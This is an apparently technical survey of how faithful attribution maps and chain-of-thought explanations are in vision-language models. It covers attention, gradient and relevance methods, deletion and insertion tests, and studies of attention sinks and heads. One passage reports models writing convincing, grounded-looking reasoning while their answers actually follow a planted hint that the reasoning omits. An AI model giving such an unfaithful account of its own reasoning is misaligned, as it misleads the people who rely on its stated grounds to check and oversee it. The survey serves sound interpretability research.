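# Faithfulness and Grounding of Attribution Maps and Chain-of-Thought Explanations in Vision-Language Models

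## Attribution, chain of thought and the meaning of faithfulness

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes an image and text as input and writes text. People use VLMs to answer questions about photographs, charts, scanned documents and medical images, and they often want to know what an answer is based on. Researchers have two main ways of explaining a VLM's answer. Attribution gives each part of the input a score for how much it contributed to the answer. A chain of thought is the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers. Both methods predate today's VLMs. Researchers developed attribution on image classifiers and text-only language models, and chain of thought on text-only language models. Both kinds of explanation can look right to a reader without reflecting what produced the answer.

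### How a vision-language model answers

Most current VLMs consist of a vision encoder, a projector and a language model (*LRCP*, 2026). The encoder cuts the image into square patches. In the notation of *Beyond Token Stacking* (2026), an image $H$ pixels high and $W$ pixels wide, with patches $P$ pixels on a side, gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches. For example, a 448 by 448 pixel image with a patch size of 14 gives 1,024 patches. The encoder turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers). Its layers pass information between patches, so each vector also carries some information about the patch's surroundings.

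The projector is a small network that converts these vectors into the form in which the language model represents words. Its outputs are the image tokens. Some models compress at this point: according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), Qwen3-VL merges each two-by-two block of encoder features into one image token, which would turn 1,024 patches into 256 tokens. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, write the whole arrangement in one line:

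$$p(a \mid x, q) = f(a \mid [Z;\, \mathrm{emb}(q)])$$

Here $x$ is the image, $q$ the question and $a$ the answer. $Z$ stands for the image tokens, $\mathrm{emb}(q)$ for the question's word vectors, and the semicolon joins the two into one sequence. The language model $f$ processes the image tokens exactly as it processes word vectors.

It then writes its response one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, give the standard formula:

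$$p(y \mid I, q) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid I, q, y_{<t})$$

Each token $y_t$ is conditioned on the image $I$, the question $q$ and everything the model has already written, $y_{<t}$, but the formula does not require the model to use all three.

A correct answer is weak evidence that a vision-language model used the image, because the model can often answer from the question alone. Lee and colleagues attached a vision encoder to GLM-5.2, a text-only language model with 743 billion parameters, by training only a projector of about 50 million parameters between them. On MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level questions about images, the system answered 56.8% correctly with the images and 42.3% without them, where random guessing would give 12.2%. The above-chance score without images reflects the language prior, which is what a model expects from the text and its training without looking. Yuan and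 colleagues note that the makers of MMMU-Pro had already removed questions that text-only models answered correctly. On the related MMMU benchmark, the benefit of the images varied widely by subject. Seeing the images raised accuracy in accounting from 36.7% to 56.7% but lowered it in art from 63.3% to 56.7%.

### What each explanation reports

An attribution method starts from an output that the researcher picks, such as the answer word or the whole response, and scores every input token by its contribution to that output. The scores of the image tokens, placed over the corresponding patches, form an attribution map. Some methods compute the scores from the model's attention weights or gradients, and others hide parts of the image and record what changes. The map shows where the evidence was in the image, but not how the model used it. It also assumes that different parts of the input contribute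 independently of each other. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call this the linearity assumption and decline to endorse it. The assumption is a problem for a question such as whether two mugs match, because neither mug helps answer it without the other.

A chain of thought contains more than an attribution map, since it states both what the image contains and what follows from it. *Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) therefore splits chains into perception steps, which read something from the image, and reasoning steps, which draw on what earlier steps established.

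A model's training affects how readily it writes a chain and how long that chain is. An instruction-tuned model has learned from examples to follow requests, and typically reasons step by step when the prompt tells it to. A chain-supervised model has also learned from worked examples of reasoning. *LLaVA-CoT* (2024), for instance, describes a model trained on 100,000 examples of four-stage chains. A reasoning-trained model has had further training, usually reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers, and writes a long chain before answering by default. Qwen3-VL comes in both "non-thinking" and "thinking" versions. The Qwen Team fine-tuned the thinking version on long chains before reinforcement learning, and removed mathematics problems that one of its models could solve without the image.

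### Faithful, plausible, grounded

Most of this literature starts from Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between faithful and plausible explanations. A faithful explanation, in their words, "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction", while a plausible one convinces people. Authors confuse the two because they often occur together, but neither implies the other.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They illustrate the problem with a made-up system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system than without it, because sensible-looking highlights would signal a correct answer, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model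 decides.

The same problem arises with images. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, imagine a classifier that labels a picture "car" because of the road. A map highlighting the road would be accurate but would score badly against a human-drawn box around the car. *GLIMPSE* (2025), which proposes an attribution method for VLMs, adds that comparing maps with human attention penalises a map that correctly reflects a model's hallucination.

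Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation simpler than the model has to leave something out, so it is always possible to find an input on which the two differ. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that it is more useful to establish how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs, than to keep proving that it is not perfectly faithful.

In a vision-language model, a statement or answer is grounded if the content of the image supports it and the model derived it from that content. Usage varies. Uppaal and colleagues call the match between a perception step and the image "visual faithfulness", but this is grounding, not faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense.

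A chain of thought can be faithful even when the answer is not grounded in the image. Suppose a model is given a photo of a kitchen and the question "What colour is the mug beside the kettle?" The kettle hides the mug, and the chain reads, "I cannot make out the mug. Most mugs are white, so I will guess white." If the model did get "white" from its language prior, the chain is faithful because it reports the guess that produced the answer. The answer is still ungrounded because nothing in the photo supports it.

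Now suppose a blue mug is in plain view and the prompt includes the line "I think it's blue." The model's chain of thought reads, "There is a blue mug beside the kettle, its handle turned to the left," and its answer is "blue." The description is grounded, including the position of the handle, which the hint never mentioned. But if the same model answers "red" when the hint says red and "white" when there is no hint, then the answer came from the hint, and a chain that leaves the hint out is unfaithful. It is also the more convincing of the two chains. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that an explanation that is both plausible and unfaithful may be the worst case, giving the example of a judge who trusts a model's stated grounds for predicting that a defendant will reoffend.

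Something similar to the second mug example happens in real models. In *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) added misleading hints to the text of mathematics problems with diagrams. Reasoning-trained models could produce long, fluent chains of thought that looked visually grounded while their answers followed the hint.

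Some authors require more than accurate reporting. In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) study chains that mix text with crops of the image. They count a chain as faithful only if its text and its crops both influence the answer and each contains enough information to reach the correct one. A chain that admits a guess would fail this standard but pass Jacovi and Goldberg's, so a percentage of "faithful" chains is hard to interpret unless the definition is given.

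### The paths from image to answer

The second mug was a case of the answer arriving by a route that the chain left out. The possible routes are few:

- image and question → answer
- image and question → chain of thought → answer

Uppaal and colleagues make the same distinction and observe that many evaluations assume the second route. That assumption is risky because, in the token-by-token formula, the answer token still has direct access to the image and the question, even after a long chain. The direct route may carry accurate visual information that the chain omits, or it may carry only the language prior.

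To find out which route mattered, researchers intervene on one variable, setting it to a chosen value while holding others fixed, and record what happens to the answer. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (Wang, Peng et al., 2026) uses the standard notation, in which $do(X=x)$ sets $X$ to $x$ and cuts every arrow leading into $X$. The natural indirect effect is the part of an effect that passes through an intermediate variable. In the kitchen example, we could measure it by keeping the photo of the blue mug but replacing the model's chain with the one it writes for an otherwise identical photo of a red mug. If the answer changes to red, the chain carried the information about color.

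The common tests differ in which arrows they cut.

| Intervention | What it cuts | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Mask or withhold the image; let the model respond afresh | Every route from the hidden content | The question and the language prior |
| Mask the image; keep the original response fixed | The direct route from the hidden content to each token | The question, and whatever the fixed chain already states about the image |
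| Shorten or corrupt the chain | The route from the lost part of the chain to the answer | The direct route from image and question |
| Plant a cue, such as a hint | Nothing; it adds a known cause | Every route |

The third row is complicated by the possibility, which Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) point out in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, that a hidden variable drives both the chain and the answer. The model might settle on "blue" internally, then write an accurate account of the mug followed by the answer. Deleting the account would not change the answer, even though the account was true to what had happened. They add that the model would not have written an edited chain itself, so it may also react to one in an unusual way. Truncation tests measure whether the answer depends on the written chain, which is a narrower question than whether the chain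 reports the cause correctly.

### Deletion and insertion

The usual tests for attribution maps are deletion and insertion, which Petsiuk and colleagues introduced for image classifiers. Deletion removes the highest-scored parts of the image first and tracks how fast the probability of the output falls. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the parts in the same order. If the highest-scored parts are the ones that mattered to the output, the probability should fall quickly during deletion and rise quickly during insertion.

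Yuan and colleagues adapt the tests to VLMs. They have the model write one response and then freeze it. They sort the input tokens by attribution score, split them into at most 20 groups, and blur or restore the matching image regions one group at a time, encoding the altered image anew at every step. After step $k$ they compute how probable the frozen response of $n$ tokens still is:

$$f_k = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(y_t \mid X^{(k)}, y_{<t})\right)$$

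$X^{(k)}$ is the altered input, and $f_k$ is the average probability per token (a geometric mean). They rescale this so that the intact input scores 1 and the fully altered one scores 0, and take the area under the curve (AUC) by the trapezoidal rule:

$$r_k = \frac{f_k - f_{\text{altered}}}{f_{\text{intact}} - f_{\text{altered}}}, \qquad \mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{r_{k-1}+r_k}{2}$$

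$K$ is the number of steps. Their version also smooths out reversals, so a deletion curve can only fall and an insertion curve can only rise.

Suppose the kitchen photo has four patches, the response is the one word "blue", and the map ranks the patches in the order mug, kettle, window, floor. The two tests might run as follows, with invented probabilities.

| Step | Visible in deletion | $f_k$ | $r_k$ | Visible in insertion | $f_k$ | $r_k$ |
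|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | all four | 0.90 | 1.00 | none | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 1 | kettle, window, floor | 0.30 | 0.25 | mug | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| 2 | window, floor | 0.18 | 0.10 | mug, kettle | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 3 | floor | 0.14 | 0.05 | mug, kettle, window | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| 4 | none | 0.10 | 0.00 | all four | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The deletion area is (1.25 + 0.35 + 0.15 + 0.05) / 8 = 0.225, and the insertion area is (0.70 + 1.60 + 1.85 + 1.95) / 8 = 0.7625. A map with the reverse ranking would produce the same inputs in reverse order, so it would score 0.7625 for deletion and 0.225 for insertion, which is worse on both measures. Real methods differ much less. Yuan and colleagues tested eight on MMStar, a benchmark whose questions are designed to require the image, and found insertion areas from 0.497 to 0.600 and deletion areas from 0.352 to 0.463.

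Deletion tests whether a region is necessary (the answer fails without it), and insertion tests whether it is sufficient (the answer survives on it alone). The two tests can disagree, for example if a mirror on the kitchen wall reflects the mug. With the mug hidden, the model could still get the colour from the reflection, so deletion would make the mug look unimportant, while insertion would show that the mug alone was enough.

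### What the tests assume

Both tests assume that a partly erased image is a fair input. Petsiuk and colleagues noted that a classifier may report a balloon when an oval region is restored on a plain canvas, so they started insertion from a blurred image. For deletion they used flat colour, because a good classifier can fill in small blurred areas from their surroundings. Later work has not settled on one choice. GLIMPSE starts insertion from a blurred image and *Saliency-R1* (2026) from a blank canvas, so areas under the curve from different papers are not comparable.

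The artefacts can be large. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) retrained image classifiers on the altered images, so that the training data included images with holes, and accuracy then fell far less than it had without retraining. Much of the original drop had come from the unfamiliar inputs rather than from lost information. The drawback, which the paper acknowledges, is that the retrained model is no longer the one the map was meant to explain.

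Insertion is probably more affected by unrealistic images than deletion. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion because its first steps stay close to the real image, whereas insertion starts far from it. It also finds that spread-out maps score better on insertion and sharp maps score better on deletion. *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (2025) reduces the problem by reporting results only for the first 10%, 20% and 30% of the image removed or restored. A good score still doesn't guarantee that a map is faithful. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, shows that the rankings of methods change from study to study, and cites a deliberately wrong map, Fake-CAM, that beat leading methods on existing metrics.

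Freezing the response also assumes that its probability is the right thing to measure. This is nearly true for a one-word answer, but in a long chain the average can hide a large drop in the probability of the word that matters. Suppose that in a response of 100 tokens, 99 keep a probability of 0.95 while "blue" drops from 0.90 to 0.10. The score $f$ falls only from about 0.95 to 0.93. Rescaling restores the curve to its full height, but its shape then depends on whichever tokens react to the blur, and these may be descriptive phrases with no bearing on the answer. The frozen chain can also give away the answer. If it already contains "the mug is blue", the final "blue" stays probable even after the mug is removed from the image.

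Yuan and colleagues define a faithful attribution as one whose top-ranked tokens, when removed, make the response's probability drop faster. Building the test into the definition makes faithfulness measurable, but ties it to one fixed response and one way of blurring.

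## Attention and gradient maps over the image

Many attribution maps for VLMs use numbers that the language model already computes while it writes an answer. These maps take little compute because they need only one forward pass, plus a backward pass if the method uses gradients. They require access to the model's internals, which the makers of closed models don't provide. Different methods' scores measure different things, even when the heatmaps look alike.

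### Raw attention and rollout

The language model inside a VLM is a stack of layers, each with several attention heads. A head lets one position in the sequence collect information from the positions before it. Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues (2026), in *WISH*, write the weights of head $h$ in layer $\ell$ in the standard way:

$$A^{\ell,h} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{Q^{\ell,h}\,(K^{\ell,h})^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

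The queries $Q$ and keys $K$ are two projections of the token vectors, and $d_k$ is the dimension of each key. The softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. A third projection gives each token a value vector, and the head's output at position $i$ is the sum of these value vectors, with the one from position $j$ weighted by $A_{i,j}$.

To explain one answer word, a researcher takes the row for the position $t$ that predicts the word, keeps the entries that belong to image tokens, and averages over all $L$ layers and $H$ heads:

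$$m_j = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} A^{\ell,h}_{t,j}$$

In a text model, $m_j$ is the score of the $j$-th word. For an image, researchers have to map the scores back onto the patch grid, which means undoing whatever the model did to the image. *AnswerMap* (2026), which proposes a method that doesn't use model internals, lists variable resolution, tiling and token merging among the obstacles. Researchers often rescale the image scores to add up to 1, since text takes most of the weight. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that an image token in LLaVA-1.5-7B receives less attention than a text token at every layer.

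The score $m_j$ measures how much attention the model gave a position, but not whether the value vector there held useful information or whether later layers used that information. In the kitchen example, a head could put 40% of its weight on the mug and still have no effect on the word "blue".

Raw attention has another weakness. After the first layer, a position no longer holds only its own token. The word "mug" in the question comes after the image, so its vector may already contain what earlier layers collected from the mug's patch. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced attention rollout for text models to follow these indirect routes. Rollout averages the heads of each layer into one matrix $\bar A^{\ell}$, adds the identity matrix $I$ for the residual connection that carries each vector forward unchanged, and multiplies the layers together:

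$$\hat A^{\ell} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\bar A^{\ell} + I\right), \qquad R = \hat A^{L}\,\hat A^{L-1}\cdots \hat A^{1}$$

The entry $R_{t,j}$ sums over every path from input token $j$ to position $t$. If the attention weight from the answer position to the word "mug" is 0.5, and the weight from that word to the mug's patch one layer earlier is 0.4, rollout adds 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 (before the halving) for the path through the word, which a map of the last layer would miss. The formula applies unchanged to VLMs because image and text tokens share one sequence. But it doesn't include the output word, so rollout gives the same map for "blue" as for "white" at the same position and can't separate evidence for an answer from evidence against it.

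### Gradients and relevance

A gradient brings the output word back in. If $y$ is the score of the word "blue", then $\partial y / \partial A_{t,j}$ is the rate at which that score would change if the attention weight rose slightly. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-Model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, multiply each weight by its gradient, set negative products to zero, average over heads and pass the result up through the layers:

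$$\bar A^{\ell} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h}\left(\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^{\ell,h}}\odot A^{\ell,h}\right)^{+}, \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar A^{\ell} R$$

Here $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication and $R$ starts as the identity matrix. Several image-text models of the time kept words and image regions in separate streams, so the method tracks four relevance matrices (words to words, words to regions, regions to words, and regions to regions). A current VLM with one shared sequence needs only one matrix.

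The target, meaning the score to differentiate, was harder to adapt to VLMs. The older models mostly chose from a fixed list of answers, so they had one such score, but a VLM writes a string of tokens, each with its own gradient. *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2026) uses selected output positions as the target. GLIMPSE, the attribution method from the previous section, fuses gradient-weighted attention across layers and combines the token maps into one map for the whole response.

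There is little agreement on how to combine layers. *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models* (2025), which studies models that read charts, uses

$$L_q = \sum_{k}\sum_{h} F^{k}_{h,q}\odot \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\frac{\partial y}{\partial F^{k}_{h,q}}\right)$$

where $F^{k}_{h,q}$ is the attention of head $h$ in layer $k$ for output token $q$, and the ReLU sets negative gradients to zero. The study also tried multiplying the layers together, as rollout does, and kept the sum because it "captured more interesting artifacts". That is a judgement about plausibility, and it leaves open which version is more faithful.

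Gradients are also local. They measure how the output responds to a tiny change in the attention weights, whereas a user usually wants to know what would happen if the evidence were removed.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) avoids gradients as the unit of account. It began as a way to explain image classifiers pixel by pixel. It starts from the output's score and hands it backwards, layer by layer, so that the total stays roughly constant. In a linear layer with outputs $z_k = \sum_j w_{kj}x_j$, each input receives relevance in proportion to what it contributed:

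$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{w_{kj}\,x_j}{z_k + \varepsilon}\,R_k$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. Attention layers do not fit this rule, because they contain a softmax and because they multiply two quantities that both depend on the input, the weights and the value vectors. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) derived rules for both steps in *AttnLRP*. For the product $O = AV$, the weights get half of the relevance and the values get the other half:

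$$R(A_{ij}) = \sum_p \frac{A_{ij}V_{jp}}{2\,O_{ip}+\varepsilon}\,R(O_{ip})$$

For a softmax with inputs $x$ and outputs $s$, the rule is

$$R(x_j) = x_j\left(R(s_j) - s_j\sum_k R(s_k)\right)$$

AttnLRP accounts for what a patch contributed as well as how much attention weight it received, and its scores can be negative. Image tokens need no special rule. Each image token's score is the sum of the relevance that reaches the entries of its vector. Because the vision encoder has already mixed information between patches, pixel scores require propagating relevance further back, through the projector and encoder.

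Conserving the total doesn't make a map faithful, though. The even split between weights and values is a convention, and other splits would also conserve the total. *AnswerMap* describes a test by Wu and colleagues (2024) on transformer image classifiers, in which plain LRP scored near random. Chefer and colleagues' relevance method scored highest, but even the best methods were only moderately faithful. Plain LRP lacks the rules that AttnLRP added for attention, so its poor result doesn't apply to AttnLRP.

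### Token activation maps

Researchers on text models often use the "logit lens", which applies the model's final vocabulary matrix $W_U$ to a vector from somewhere in the network to see which words that vector favours. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, apply the same idea to the image tokens. With $z_j^L$ for the final-layer vector at image token $j$, the activation for the word $y_t$ is

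$$a_t(j) = \left[W_U\, z_j^{L}\right]_{y_t}$$

A map of $a_t$ on its own would be contaminated by the words already written. In a caption about a mug beside a kettle, the map for "kettle" may still light up the mug. The method (TAM) therefore subtracts an estimate of the interference from earlier words and filters out isolated spikes. In outline:

$$\mathrm{TAM}_t(j) = \mathrm{filter}\left(a_t(j) - \sum_{s<t}\lambda_s\,a_s(j)\right)$$

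The $\lambda_s$ are estimated weights. TAM measures how strongly a patch's vector points towards a word, which is easy to interpret when the word names an object. *AnswerMap* notes that TAM is not useful for answers such as a pair of coordinates.

TAM's scores also come from the final-layer vectors at the image positions, which don't affect the answer. Each layer takes its input from the layer below, and no layer comes after the final one to use these vectors. The scores can still be a good indicator of what earlier layers held, and deletion tests can check whether they are.

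### Whether attention can explain an answer

The dispute over whether attention explains a model's predictions began with text. In *Attention Is Not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) kept the rest of each trained text classifier fixed and searched for attention weights as different as possible from the originals. They often found very different weights that gave nearly the same prediction. If most of the weight in a film review can move from "dreadful" to a neutral word and the classifier still predicts a negative review, a heatmap over "dreadful" looks like a poor explanation of that prediction.

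Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention Is Not Not Explanation* that the alternative weights were found by searching one example at a time, not by training a model. They also argued that a second possible explanation does not make the first one false, since the original classifier still used its original weights to make the prediction.

Jain and Wallace's result has a mechanical cause that also applies to VLMs. If two positions hold similar value vectors, moving weight from one to the other barely changes the head's output. Neighbouring patches of the same mug probably hold similar vectors, because the encoder has let them exchange information. The result is therefore a reason to distrust fine detail in an attention map. It is less of a reason to think that the mug didn't matter, which hiding the mug would test directly.

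*See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the attention in VLMs goes to a few image tokens unrelated to the text, known as attention sinks. The usual explanation is that the softmax forces each head's attention weights to sum to 1, even when the head has no useful information to gather. *Look Where You Say You're Looking* (2026) found that a disproportionate share of visual attention goes to patches on the image border, where an annotator would rarely draw a box. It recorded attention at every layer and head of four VLMs on 1,800 image-question pairs and computed an enrichment score, which is the share of visual attention a set of patches receives divided by the set's share of all patches. In a 32 by 32 grid, for example, the outermost ring contains 124 of the 1,024 patches, or about 12%, so it would score 1 if it received about 12% of the visual attention.

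Sinks may explain why raw attention does well on some questions and badly on others. In *AnswerMap*'s tests on Qwen3-VL-4B, greying out the most-attended eighth of the image changed 18.8% of correct answers about text in images, while greying out a random region changed 8.2%. For correct answers about objects and relations, the figures were 3.0% and 4.5%.

### The heads that localise

Several studies have found that attention heads differ in importance, which averaging over all of them ignores. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs a Few Attention Heads for Visual Grounding*, identified a few heads whose attention picks out the object that a phrase refers to. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) compared maps from all heads, from the top 20 "visual retrieval heads", and from all heads except those 20. Maps from the top 20 kept the focus on the named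 object, and that focus mostly disappeared when those heads were excluded. Masking them also made the model draw its bounding box in the wrong place, which is evidence that they help locate the object.

*Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) reports a similar concentration in an ablation study of spatial relations. Disabling 7 attention heads in Ministral, 0.8% of the total, removed more than 90% of the score gap between the correct and incorrect directions. But no small set of heads was sufficient to produce the behaviour, so a map built from the few necessary heads may omit other components they depend on.

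Neither study settles which heads to use for a given word. Wahba and colleagues' method, WISH, ranks heads by estimating what would happen to the word if the head could no longer draw on certain image tokens. Blocking a set of tokens $R$ removes their attention weights, and the softmax spreads the freed weight over everything else. To first order, the resulting drop in the word's score is

$$\Delta(R) \approx \frac{\sum_{j\in R} A_j\,(G_j - \bar G)}{1-\sum_{j\in R}A_j}$$

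$A_j$ is the head's attention weight on token $j$, $G_j$ is the gradient of the word's score with respect to that weight, and $\bar G$ is the attention-weighted average of $G_j$ over all tokens. The score is the word's logit-lens score at the head's own layer.

Suppose an attention head puts 0.4 of its weight on the mug, 0.1 on the wall and 0.5 on the question, with gradients for "blue" of 2, 0 and 0.5. The weighted average gradient is 0.8 + 0 + 0.25 = 1.05, and blocking the mug lowers the score for "blue" by 0.4 × (2 − 1.05) / 0.6, or about 0.63. If the three gradients were equal, blocking the mug would not change the score, even though the head's attention map would be the same.

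WISH sums this effect over the image tokens that support the word, sorts all heads by the total, and keeps those above the point where the curve flattens. For the word "sheep" in one LLaVA-1.5 caption, it kept 71 of 1,024 heads. It then builds the map from the positive gradients of the selected heads, filtered to remove isolated spikes. In each of six models, the estimated effect had a median rank correlation of at least 0.999 with the drop measured by blocking the tokens.

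Wahba and colleagues then blocked the selected heads from the whole image. The log-probability of the target word fell by 0.21 to 0.88 on PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs with outlined objects, and by 0.53 to 1.75 on COCO captions. Blocking the same number of random heads changed it by at most 0.04. They also chose heads whose attention or gradients best matched the object's correct outline. On average, blocking these heads had at most 37% of the effect of blocking the heads WISH selected. So even a heatmap that matches the object's outline is weak evidence that a head influenced the word.

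The same paper compares maps by deletion. It reports the drop in log-probability, so a higher area is better, unlike in the deletion scores of the previous section. These are its results for Qwen3-VL-8B:

| Map | ImageNet (class names) | VQAv2 (answers to questions) | PASCAL VOC (captions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.18 | 0.80 | 1.19 |
| Chefer and colleagues' relevance | 0.44 | 0.65 | 1.11 |
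| DEX-AR | 0.68 | 0.79 | 1.54 |
| TAM | 0.62 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| WISH | 1.03 | 0.92 | 1.99 |

DEX-AR uses attention gradients from all heads and weights each head by how much it relies on the image rather than the text. Across the six models, WISH beat both TAM and DEX-AR in 40 of 48 comparisons. But the order of the other methods depends heavily on the task, so a ranking on ImageNet is little help in choosing a method for question answering. Raw attention came last on class names and second on visual questions. On GLM-4.6V-Flash, Grad-CAM, an older gradient method designed for image classifiers, had the best deletion score on the visual questions (1.32, compared with 1.11 for WISH).

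WISH also found a case where human judges would probably mark down a correct map. When a model writes "a horse", the map for "a" already highlights the horse. To test whether this was noise, Wahba and colleagues deleted the regions highlighted for different function words in the same caption. Deleting the region for "a" lowered the probability of "horse" more than deleting the regions for the other function words, and this held on average for all seven methods they compared. TAM's benchmark penalises maps that highlight anything for a function word.

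### Faithfulness that varies by input and by training

A single benchmark score can hide large differences between images. *Visual Attention Faithfulness in Vision-Language Models Is Heterogeneous* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the faithfulness of attention varies from input to input. According to *AnswerMap*, the study often found inputs for which no single attended region was necessary for the answer.

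That pattern has at least two possible explanations. The model may have answered from its language prior without using the information its attention heads collected, or the image may contain the evidence twice, as with the mug and its reflection in the mirror. Hiding all the attended regions at once would help separate the two, because the answer should change only if it depended on evidence in the image.

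Training also affects how much the attended regions matter to a model's answer. *NAS-PO* (2026) proposes a form of reinforcement learning that rewards certain attention patterns. It tests the effect by removing either the most-attended 15% of image patches or the least-attended 15%, and comparing how often the answer changes. The difference between the two rates was 0.31 for the new method and 0.13 for GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method.

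*Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) trains a separate component to select image regions for the model to use. Masking the regions this component attended to cut accuracy on V\* Bench, a test of finding small details, from 83.8% to 36.5%, while masking the same number of random regions cut it only to 77.7%. The component's attention map predicts the loss in accuracy well because the model is designed to route visual evidence through that component. The result is therefore only weak evidence about attention in models trained without one.

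### Sharp maps and correct answers

People often treat a focused attention map as a sign that the answer is right. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports the same data and numbers, so the two papers are effectively one study.

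The 3,090 items consisted of 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present, 90 open-ended questions, and 2,000 questions about counting and spatial relations. For each layer, the researchers averaged attention over heads and answer tokens and normalised it into a distribution $\tilde m$ over patches. They then measured how spread out it was by its entropy,

$$H_s = -\sum_{s}\tilde m_s \log \tilde m_s$$

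and how fragmented it was by keeping the patches in the top 30% of attention and counting the separate clusters beyond the first. The correlation with correctness was 0.001 for the number of clusters (95% confidence interval −0.034 to 0.036) and −0.012 for entropy (−0.047 to 0.024). A classifier trained on 11 features of the attention maps was right about correctness 52 to 55% of the time, close to chance.

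Attention was of some use in these models. Masking the 30% of patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points in LLaVA and 11.3 in PaliGemma. Some of each drop might also have occurred if a random 30% had been masked, since *Decompose, Look, and Reason* shows that random masking can lower accuracy by several points.

A model can get its evidence from the right place and misread it, so the near-zero correlation between attention maps and correctness doesn't prove that the maps are unfaithful. If the mug is teal and the model answers "blue", a sharp map over the mug may accurately show where the model got its evidence. A faithful map for a wrong answer should look different from one for a right answer only if the error came from looking in the wrong place.

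The two measures also test only part of the popular belief. People trust a map that is focused on the *relevant* region, but entropy and cluster counts don't measure relevance. Attention concentrated on one sink at the border would score as very focused. A question such as "How many mugs are there?" also requires attention to several places, so fragmentation may be a good sign for counting but a bad one for naming an object, and pooling the tasks could cancel out these effects. Some evidence suggests that the maps contain more information than the two measures capture. A larger classifier using all 32 layers of one model's attention reached an AUROC of 0.725, where AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer outranks a randomly chosen wrong one. However, a classifier using a single layer's internal vectors reached 0.956, which makes those vectors a much better signal of whether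 an answer is right.

*Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, ICLR 2026) measures whether attention falls on the relevant part of an image, using images in which people had marked the region containing the evidence. It compares attention inside and outside the marked regions, layer by layer. Attention in early layers had no clear spatial pattern. In deeper layers (roughly 16 to 26 in the paper's examples), it concentrated on the marked evidence whether the final answer was right or wrong. In one error, the model appears to have connected the brand name "logitech" with the phrase "nano receiver", which the researchers attribute to how often the two occur together in training text.

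This is more consistent with Mann and colleagues' result than it first seems. If attention falls on the evidence whether the answer is right or wrong, its location is a poor predictor of whether the answer is correct.

The title's "seeing" is still an interpretation. A high attention weight on a price tag shows that the model drew on the tag's vectors, but the encoder may never have captured the digits. Liu, Chen and colleagues got stronger evidence by intervening. They used about 100 examples to choose the layers whose attention best matched the marked evidence, replaced isolated spikes in the attention maps with the average of their neighbours, and used the result to highlight part of the image before asking the question again. This raised accuracy in LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL models without training. In the cases it fixed, the image contained the information and the model could use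 it. However, the highlighting may have helped by making distractions less prominent rather than by getting the model to use information it had already extracted.

*SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) found two kinds of failure in models asked to describe differences between images. In some cases, the model barely attended to the region where the images differed. In others, it attended to the right region but described the wrong attribute. The paper calls the second kind post-hoc rationalisation, in which a plausible story overrides what the model attended to. An attention map can't establish this, because a model that misperceived the attribute and accurately reported what it perceived would produce the same map and the same sentence.

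The best recent result for plain attention comes from charts. *Attention-Guided Saliency Maps for Interpreting Visualization Literacy in VLMs* (Hutchinson, Mehdaoui and Madhyastha, 2026) combines attention over all heads and layers, without gradients or head selection, and projects it onto the patch grid for each answer token. The maps pass a deletion test, which Hutchinson et al. take as validation of the maps' causal faithfulness. This is compatible with the weak results on photographs, since raw attention also beat random regions on *AnswerMap*'s questions about text in images. But much of a typical chart is blank, so a map could beat random deletion by highlighting any printed marks, relevant or not. A harder test would compare the highlighted bar or label with other bars and labels in the same chart.

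## Maps made by hiding or isolating parts of the image

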